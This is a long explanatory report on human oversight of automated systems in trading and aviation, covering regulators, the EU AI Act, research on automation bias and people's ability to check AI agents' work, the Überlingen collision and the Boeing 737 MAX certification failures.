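# Human oversight of automated trading and aviation: what regulators require, how well it works, and what public pressure can do

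## Who regulates automated trading and flying, and what they mean by human oversight

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can actually understand, question, override or stop it, and has a duty to do so. Financial markets and civil aviation have dealt with such oversight for decades. Computers choose the price, size and timing of most stock market orders and fly most of each airline flight. Public authorities in both industries decide which people must approve, watch or answer for what the computers do. The authorities work in quite different ways, and "human oversight" can mean anything from approving every action to being held responsible afterwards.

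### What computers already do

A fund that wants to buy a million shares usually has software, its own or its broker's, split the purchase into many small orders and choose a time and price for each, to avoid driving the price up. Market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, use software to update their quotes as prices move. The EU's main trading law, MiFID II, classes both as algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading in which a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only routes finished orders to an exchange. It also excludes software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided no algorithm then executes the order.

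*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, issued by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in February 2026, describes professional trading without algorithms as "an exception nowadays". Figures are harder to find, but WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an undated trade-press article written after the 2014 book *Flash Boys*, puts high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's. The full algorithmic share must be higher, because high-frequency trading is only the fastest kind of algorithmic trading.

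On an airliner, the autopilot holds a heading and altitude, and the auto-throttle sets engine power. Pilots enter or upload the route into a flight management system, which can direct the aircraft from just after take-off until landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimated that airlines use automation for 90% of flight time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). Flight-recorder data suggest that this estimate was, if anything, low. Barry (2018), in *How long do pilots really spend on autopilot?*, analysed a year of data from one fleet of Airbus A319s, covering about 14,000 flights that averaged just under 72 minutes in the air. On nearly 80% of them, the pilots flew by hand for four minutes, which is less than 6% of an average flight. This fleet flew short routes,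 and the share flown by hand would presumably be smaller on long-haul flights.

AI is now also used for two more jobs, one of which is traffic planning. The FAA's SMART software recommends routes. In a September 2026 trial over Washington, it led to new routes for 180 flights and saved about ten minutes on each, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the software now covers all 22 US en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

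The other job is trading by AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, began letting customers connect their own agents to dedicated trading accounts in May 2026. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Robinhood had 27.7 million customers in total. Some customers appear to use their agents more for research than for placing trades.

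### Who regulates what

The Congressional Research Service's *Capital Markets and Securities Regulation* (2025) describes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as the primary regulator of US capital markets. A separate agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures and most other derivatives. The SEC also supervises FINRA, a private body that the brokerage industry funds. FINRA writes rules for broker-dealers (firms registered to trade securities for customers or for themselves), examines these firms and can discipline them. According to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*, FINRA's 2026 oversight report said autonomous AI agents need new forms of supervision.

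In the EU, national authorities supervise trading firms day to day, and ESMA tries to make their supervision consistent. Its February 2026 briefing does not bind these authorities, and they need not explain why they depart from it. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms and markets behave, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The consultancy Deloitte advises firms in Britain to consider ESMA's briefing too, because the FCA set out a similar agenda in its August 2025 review of algorithmic trading controls.

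One order can cross several of these jurisdictions. Robinhood serves British customers through a company that the FCA regulates, and that company passes their orders to an American affiliate that the SEC and FINRA regulate.

Aviation has fewer regulators than trading, and they have wider powers. The FAA certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and oversees airlines. It also runs US air traffic control, so it is both the regulator and the user of SMART. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs for the EU and drafts the safety rules that the European Commission adopts, while national authorities do much of the local supervision. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) took over EASA's functions for the UK after Brexit.

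The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body that grew out of a 1944 treaty, sits above the national and European regulators. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it helps governments agree on technical standards, which they then write into their own rules. ICAO has no power to enforce these standards. It cannot close a country's airspace or condemn an airline for poor safety, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021). Its standards therefore reach pilots only through a national or European regulator.

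### Approval before use, or responsibility afterwards

Aviation authorities approve designs before anyone uses them. To get an aircraft certified, a manufacturer must show the FAA or EASA that it meets safety requirements, including those for the autopilot and the controls for switching it off. Authorities also regulate how automation is used in daily operation. Under US rules, pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height, and airlines need FAA authorisation for certain advanced procedures that depend on automation.

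Market regulators license the firm and then mostly leave it to build, test and limit its own software. An EU firm must test its algorithms before use and after any material change. It must also assess its compliance article by article every year, and the national authority checks that it has done this properly. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule makes broker-dealers responsible for automatic checks on orders before they reach the market. Neither system requires a regulator to approve each algorithm before it trades.

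The pace of change probably explains much of this difference. A trading firm may retrain a model in any week, whereas an airliner's design stays largely fixed for years. The difference affects human oversight because an aviation authority examines the pilot's controls and displays together with the aircraft before it carries passengers. A trading firm decides for itself, within broad rules, how much its staff can see and what they can stop, and a regulator may look closely only after something has gone wrong.

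### Where the EU's AI Act stands

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across industries and requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. It has little direct effect on trading or aviation, so it leaves the division just described largely in place.

Some financial uses of AI count as high-risk, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, according to the law firm William Fry. ESMA notes that AI-based trading is not on the list, although the list is reviewed every year. Transparency duties may still apply to a trading system if its maker intends it to interact directly with people. Otherwise, MiFID II and the detailed rules under it remain the relevant law.

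The Act lists civil aviation law in "Section B" of an annex, and only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in that section. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account whenever it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, kept this arrangement and left the existing aviation authorities and procedures in place. It also extended the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for turning the requirements into aviation guidance. A second proposal, due in 2026, is to incorporate that guidance into the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's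 *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

The July 2026 law also postponed the Act's main deadlines. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Trading firms don't have to put a person in charge of an algorithm by either date. When the human-oversight requirement will apply in cockpits depends on when the Commission adopts the aviation rules.

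### In the loop, on the loop, and accountable

A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until that person approves each action. ESMA gives the example of a trader who must authorise orders before they go to an exchange. It says the rules on algorithmic trading still apply to these orders because a computer has set their terms, though some firms argue that the trader's approval takes them outside the rules. ESMA also mentions traders who authorise several orders at once. A person who approves a batch with one click has less attention for each order. SMART is an example from aviation. The FAA says that its specialists validate the software's recommendations and that controllers keep the final say.

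A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A Robinhood customer whose agent trades without asking is on the loop, with a notification of each trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent. An airline crew is on the loop for most of a flight because the autopilot steers while the pilots monitor it, and either of them can switch it off.

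*Human accountability* means that a particular person or firm must answer for the result, whatever part they played in producing it. An EU investment firm that buys a trading algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules, in ESMA's words. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation.

The aviation rule gives power to the person it holds responsible, but many other arrangements do not. ESMA acknowledges that a firm using someone else's trading system may lack direct control over it and may be unable to ensure that it meets every requirement. The firm is still responsible, and ESMA's remedy is a contract in which the supplier promises to comply. That promise may help the firm recover its losses later, but it does not help an employee who is watching a faulty algorithm trade.

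Robinhood's terms also make customers responsible for monitoring their positions and making sure the agent works as they intended. In the same disclosure, Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It says it does not supervise the agents, so the customer is the only overseer the terms provide for.

In aviation, the missing element has more often been skill. A 2013 FAA rule requires the pilot who is not flying to monitor the aircraft. In a January 2016 audit, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed 19 airline plans for initial simulator training and found that only five specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for the pilots' spoken call-outs. A regulator can therefore require monitoring well before it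 can tell whether pilots are able to do it. Airlines had until 2019 to meet the new training requirements, so the audit does not describe cockpits today.

EASA (2026), which grades AI systems by how much authority they hold, told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation chiefs that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) that the rules may hold someone responsible who knows too little, has too little time or lacks the equipment to change what happens. Yi was writing about air taxis, but the point applies equally to trading desks.

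### Four questions to ask of any oversight rule

Yi's conditions, with slight changes, can be used to test oversight rules in both trading and aviation. A rule that fails any of them may still determine who is blamed, but it does not give that person control.

- **Does the person have the information?** They need to see what the system is doing and to understand enough of it to recognise a mistake. An alert that an agent has just sold a stock may not tell the customer why.
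- **Does the person have the time?** Pilots in cruise often have minutes to work out what has gone wrong. Nobody can read orders one by one when an algorithm sends hundreds in a second, so fast trading has to rely on automatic limits that people set beforehand.
- **Does the person have the skill?** Training counts here, and so does recent practice, which is hard to come by for a pilot who flies by hand for four minutes a flight.
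- **Does the person have the authority?** They must be free to intervene without asking permission, and they need a working control to do it with. ESMA expects firms that outsource their algorithms to keep the power to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

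## Choosing what to leave to a person

Regulators have to decide what an overseer's job is before they can ask whether the overseer has the information, time, skill and authority to do it. They can leave a choice to a person, give it to a system that a person supervises, or keep people out of it when their involvement would make it more dangerous. Rules that only call for "human oversight" don't specify which arrangement applies, although people supervise some things well and others badly.

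### How much time a person has

The most common reason not to leave a task to a person is that people react too slowly. Suppose a faulty trading algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $10,000, and the person watching it needs 15 seconds to notice the problem and react. By then the algorithm has sent $150 million of orders. If every order traded and prices then moved 1% against the firm, it would lose $1.5 million.

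The exposure is the order rate times the order size times the reaction time. Training and better screens can reduce only the reaction time, and halving it would still let $75 million through. To keep the exposure to $5 million before a person stepped in, the firm would have to slow the algorithm to about 33 orders a second. It could instead set a $5 million limit in the software, which would stop the orders after half a second. People would still choose the limit and decide whether to resume trading after the algorithm hits it.

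A fault in cruise usually gives the crew more time. If an airliner lost all its engines at 35,000 feet and glided down at 2,000 feet a minute (again an illustrative figure), the crew would have about 17 minutes to try a restart and pick somewhere to land. But if cabin pressure fails at that height, pilots may have only 30 to 60 seconds of clear thinking, so they put on their oxygen masks before diagnosing the fault. Crews also have less time near the ground, as on two 737 MAX flights when a faulty automatic system pushed the nose down soon after take-off.

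Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, drew much the same line. She thought manual shut-down was workable if operators could leave the process for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

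However, people need time to understand a situation as well as to react to it. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the automation lacks that understanding and has to act on very little information. A trader might cancel every order within 15 seconds but could hardly decide in that time which ones to keep. So in fast situations, people probably need simple controls that let them leave the finer decisions until the activity has stopped.

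### What people miss when they supervise

People don't necessarily use the time they have. Bainbridge, drawing on earlier research and plant experience rather than her own experiment, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She cited work on vigilance from 1950 for this. Operators can rely on alarms instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log may not help, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

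She also pointed out that even an attentive operator may be unable to check the computer's work. A company automates a job because the computer does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Skills also fade without use, which is a particular worry in airline cockpits. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

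*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experimental evidence on two problems. Complacency, which means watching a usually reliable system less closely than one should, appeared when other tasks competed for the person's attention. Automation bias means overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, or following the system's advice when it is wrong. Both affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Teams were susceptible too, so adding a second person is less of a safeguard than it seems.

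Recent experiments with AI show in more detail where checking fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 such errors for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

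Participants did more than the mandatory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 cases they used targeted checks that produced evidence that could have exposed the error. In five of those 35, they had the evidence but did not recognize what it meant.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, an occasional visible failure will not keep supervisors alert for long. Feedback may work better. The share of errors fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first-round results, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

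People also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about what to count. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. When participants had to correct each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

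A human reviewer therefore seems better at catching a misplaced decimal point than a mistaken assumption behind a trading strategy. Even simple slips can get through. In 2022, for example, a Citigroup trader dismissed warnings about a mistaken order.

The evidence that better displays help people oversee automation is mixed. According to an undated set of slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and showing people what the system is doing can reduce the problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried a new display for an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, which showed the requirements of the task and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they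 missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

It would be a mistake to apply the 28-in-71 figure to a cockpit or a trading desk. Airline pilots, unlike programmers and online workers, train for the job and have to pass regular tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu also complain in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The general pattern probably does carry over, though, since Parasuraman and Manzey found it among experts.

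These experiments also measure what people miss but provide little evidence of what they rescue. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that safety specialists treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. A crew relies on this variation when it improvises its way out of an unforeseen failure.

### Green's case against oversight rules

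A rule that requires human supervision might make matters worse if people supervise poorly. Green (2021) argues this about courts, police forces and welfare agencies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff may use their discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input.

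Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Staff with real discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases, and US judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants. Rules that require meaningful input usually rely on explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

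Green also argues that such rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although according to Green he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

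Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone, but he sees little reason to trust an algorithm with a person checking it if the agency would not trust it otherwise.

The best reply to Green accepts most of his evidence but questions how widely it applies. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a broader definition, though they were not replying to him. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they divide the work among several groups. Some people correct or stop individual outputs, others look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system,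 and compliance staff enforce the rules. For example, a trader who cannot catch a bad order in 15 seconds can still lower the algorithm's limits after an odd morning.

People who review individual decisions can also be useful. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which people with algorithmic advice made more accurate predictions than people without it, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone.

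In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This gives regulators a reason to put people in charge of what they do best, and to be cautious about having them check work that the machine does better.

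The reply narrows Green's argument but doesn't refute it. Gaube and colleagues describe how organisations could arrange and measure oversight, but they don't show that many do. A regulator that judged oversight by the harm it prevents would also have to ask for evidence beforehand, which is Green's main demand. Aviation comes closer to meeting that demand, because authorities examine the pilot's controls and displays before an aircraft enters service. Robinhood's terms look more like the loophole he describes, because they make customers responsible for agents they may be unable to stop in time.

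### When the system should have the last word

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works directly between aircraft and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone with some of his equipment down for maintenance, told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb.

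The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own TCAS instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller had no display showing what TCAS had instructed.

A similar conflict between a controller and TCAS had almost caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, but international procedures still did not make clear enough which instruction took priority. ICAO changed them in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

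The case for this rule rests on time and coordination, and doesn't require computers to have better judgment than controllers. TCAS typically issues its instruction 35 seconds or less before the aircraft would be closest, and a radio exchange can use up much of that time. TCAS also coordinates the two manoeuvres, which protects people only if both crews comply. At Überlingen, either crew could have avoided the collision by doing the opposite of what the other did, but neither knew what the other had decided. The rule removes a choice from pilots, but in most aircraft they still fly the manoeuvre themselves.

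Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes further and takes the controls. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so that it does not interfere with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student blacked out in a hard turn and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

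By the Air Force's own count, the system had saved at least ten pilots by the early 2020s. Nobody can be sure what each pilot would have done without it, but it intervenes so late that few of them are likely to have recovered unaided.

Emergency autoland is for when the pilot can no longer fly. The FAA first certified Garmin's version for a small aircraft in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It then picks a suitable airport, broadcasts radio messages, lands the plane and stops the engine.

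Its first known use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically and landed the aircraft safely. According to the operator, the two pilots were not incapacitated but chose to leave it on because of difficult conditions, including icing and mountains. A single landing is limited evidence of how well the equipment performs, and weaker evidence of how often it will save an incapacitated pilot.

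Each of these systems deals with a narrow danger that engineers could define and test for in advance, and each takes over only briefly or as a last resort. Their success is weak evidence for handing open-ended work to automation, such as deciding what a customer should buy.

### EASA's levels of AI authority

EASA has turned the choice of human role into a scale. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 sorts aviation AI by who makes the decision and who carries it out:

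- **Level 1, assistance:** The system supplies information (1A) or helps the person choose what to do (1B). The person makes every decision and takes every action.
- **Level 2, human-AI teaming:** The system can choose and carry out actions itself, in cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B) with a person. The person can override it at any time and remains accountable for the operation.
- **Level 3, advanced automation:** The system has full authority to decide and act. At 3A a person monitors it remotely and acts as a safeguard, while at 3B nobody supervises it.

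EASA also uses a Level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without any link to a decision. The 2024 paper gave guidance only for Levels 1 and 2. A draft third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, explores Level 3, including operations in which the human user is not present. Unlike the lower levels, Level 3 raises the question of who is accountable when no person has made or supervised the decision.

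EASA grades the consequences of failure separately, because a higher level does not necessarily mean a more dangerous use. In 2024 it said it would not initially accept machine-learning components at the top assurance levels, which broadly cover functions whose failure could kill people. It planned to revisit this limit as it gained experience.

The scale is useful for describing a design, but it can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of human control. TCAS, though it is conventional software and outside this guidance, shows why. The system advises and the pilot acts, which resembles Level 1, but the pilot is required to follow the advice. At Level 2, a person may be fully able to override a system and still miss its errors, as most participants in the coding experiment did.

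### Matching the role to the time and the error

The time bands below are approximate. Where a task fits more than one row, the shorter time should normally decide the role.

| Time available | Type of error | Role for a person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds or less | A danger that engineers can define beforehand | Set and test automatic limits; decide whether to restart | Runaway orders; a fighter diving at the ground |
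| Up to about half a minute | Human advice conflicts with a proven safety system | Follow the system unless that would be unsafe | Two aircraft converging |
| Any, with no pilot fit to fly | Loss of the human operator | Start the system if it has not started itself | Emergency autoland |
| Several minutes | An obvious fault with a clear alarm | Supervise, diagnose and take over, with regular practice | Engine failure in cruise |
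| Minutes to hours | A plausible answer that is wrong | Check it against independent evidence before approving it | AI-written code |
| Days or longer | A poor goal or an unacceptable risk | Decide before use and review the results | Whether to deploy a trading algorithm |

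## Approving automated aircraft systems before they fly

Certification gives aviation authorities some of the advance evidence that Green asks for. But engineers cannot judge how dangerous a fault is without assuming how pilots will respond to it, so certification still rests partly on those assumptions.

### Rating the danger and setting the odds

Engineers begin by listing how each function could fail, whether by stopping, starting when it shouldn't, or giving false information. They then rate how severely each failure would affect the aircraft and everyone in it. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the manufacturer must develop the function's software.

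| Rating | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work, smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew close to overload, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

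The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Authorities assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would then have any given one of these failures about once every 330 years. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

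The pilots first affect the assessment when engineers rate how serious a fault would be. An autopilot that disconnects in cruise is a nuisance if the crew take over, but a disaster if nobody does. Engineers may count on a crew response that they can reasonably expect, and they don't normally include a probability that the crew will get it wrong. An optimistic assumption about the crew can therefore lower a fault's rating from "catastrophic" to "major", which makes the permitted probability 10,000 times higher.

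For hardware, engineers combine the failure rates of individual parts. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours is good enough by itself for a function whose failure would be major. Two such sensors would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, if nothing can disable both at once. Whether a function needs one sensor or two can therefore depend on a rating that relies on the pilots.

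Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate, and testing alone can't establish one. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer. Authorities therefore examine how the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard, DO-178C, calls for developers to trace every requirement down to the code and the tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Its Level A requires the most thorough testing. This process shows that the software meets its requirements, but even software that meets them perfectly will depend on a quick-thinking pilot if the requirements do.

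US rules also cover the alerts that crews see and hear. A warning calls for immediate action, a caution for immediate awareness and action later, and an advisory for awareness and possibly action later. Since 2013, another rule has required designers to help crews manage, as far as practicable, the errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This approach assumes that pilots will notice the right alert among several and connect it with the right checklist. Simulator trials can test that assumption, but pilots tend to deal with a fault faster when they know it is coming.

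### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, an automatic function that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two vanes for measuring this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

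During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could move the tail back with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". It expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it. If the movement continued, they were to use an existing checklist for a runaway tail motor, which has them cut off the motor's electricity. Boeing assumed they would react within four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator session and called the result "catastrophic". If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on a single vane.

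Airline pilots could not prepare for MCAS because their manuals did not explain it. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had asked the FAA group responsible for training requirements to leave it out. The group agreed in 2016 without knowing that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX.

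On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not trim back enough. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

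The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, took much longer than four seconds to cut off the tail motor, but landed safely. An alert that the two vanes disagreed could have helped either crew or the mechanics find the cause. The alert did not work on most MAX aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display, a fault Boeing had known about since 2017.

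After the crash, the FAA told airlines to remind crews of the runaway-motor checklist, and Boeing described MCAS to airlines in a November 2018 message. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The analysis reportedly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

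On 10 March 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut off the tail motor, as the checklist required. But they had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the backup hand wheel was extremely hard to turn. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346.

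Authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both vanes, to activate only once per event, and never to move the tail further than pilots could counter with the control column. Pilots now had to train for the MAX in a simulator.

### What the inquiries found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated an unintended MCAS movement but not the failed vane that would cause it, so its test pilots never faced the shaking column and the other alerts at the same time. The four-second assumption therefore applied to a much easier problem than the one the airline crews had. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider the combined effect of all alerts when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond.

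Indonesia's investigators reached similar conclusions about the design in October 2019, but they also blamed the faulty repair of the vane, poor maintenance records and the crew's coordination. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS. Boeing had presented the parts of MCAS in separate documents, and nobody at the agency had evaluated the function as a whole.

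Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the second accident to MCAS. The NTSB and its French counterpart agreed that MCAS played a central part but complained that the report covered too little of how the crew handled the aircraft. Even if the crew made serious mistakes, that would do little to justify Boeing's assumption, because a certification assumption has to hold for ordinary crews who are startled and busy. Two crews in under five months could not do what Boeing had expected.

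### Letting manufacturers' staff approve the work

Boeing employees did much of the FAA's approval work on the MAX. US law lets the agency delegate certification tasks to qualified outsiders, including whole units inside companies under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Unit members check designs and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. At the time of the accidents, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

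The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work alone. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending the practice would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own systems best, and delegating routine checks should free the regulator to focus on new or risky features. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended the system for these reasons in January 2020.

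Critics say delegation creates a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The House committee found cases in which unit members knew of problems but did not report them to the FAA. Delegation also makes the regulator rely on the company's view of what is risky, and that reliance probably did the most damage in this case. The FAA delegated the work on MCAS after seeing it described as a modest function, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash.

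The disagreement over what the FAA should inspect itself is mostly about who decides that a feature is routine. Few critics want the agency to inspect every seat and galley. But if the manufacturer decides what is routine, the FAA may never look closely at the feature that most needs it.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency itself has reviewed the design's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's input and whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and must report later changes to it. The FAA must approve the people who join a company's ODA unit, and managers may not interfere with them. The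 Act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

Much of this is now in place. In 2023, the FAA explained what manufacturers must disclose. In April 2024, it required them to run safety management systems (formal processes for finding and reducing risks), though existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply fully. A separate FAA rule in August 2024 updated the system safety requirements and brought them closer to Europe's. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed writing frequently used approvals into its airliner standards.

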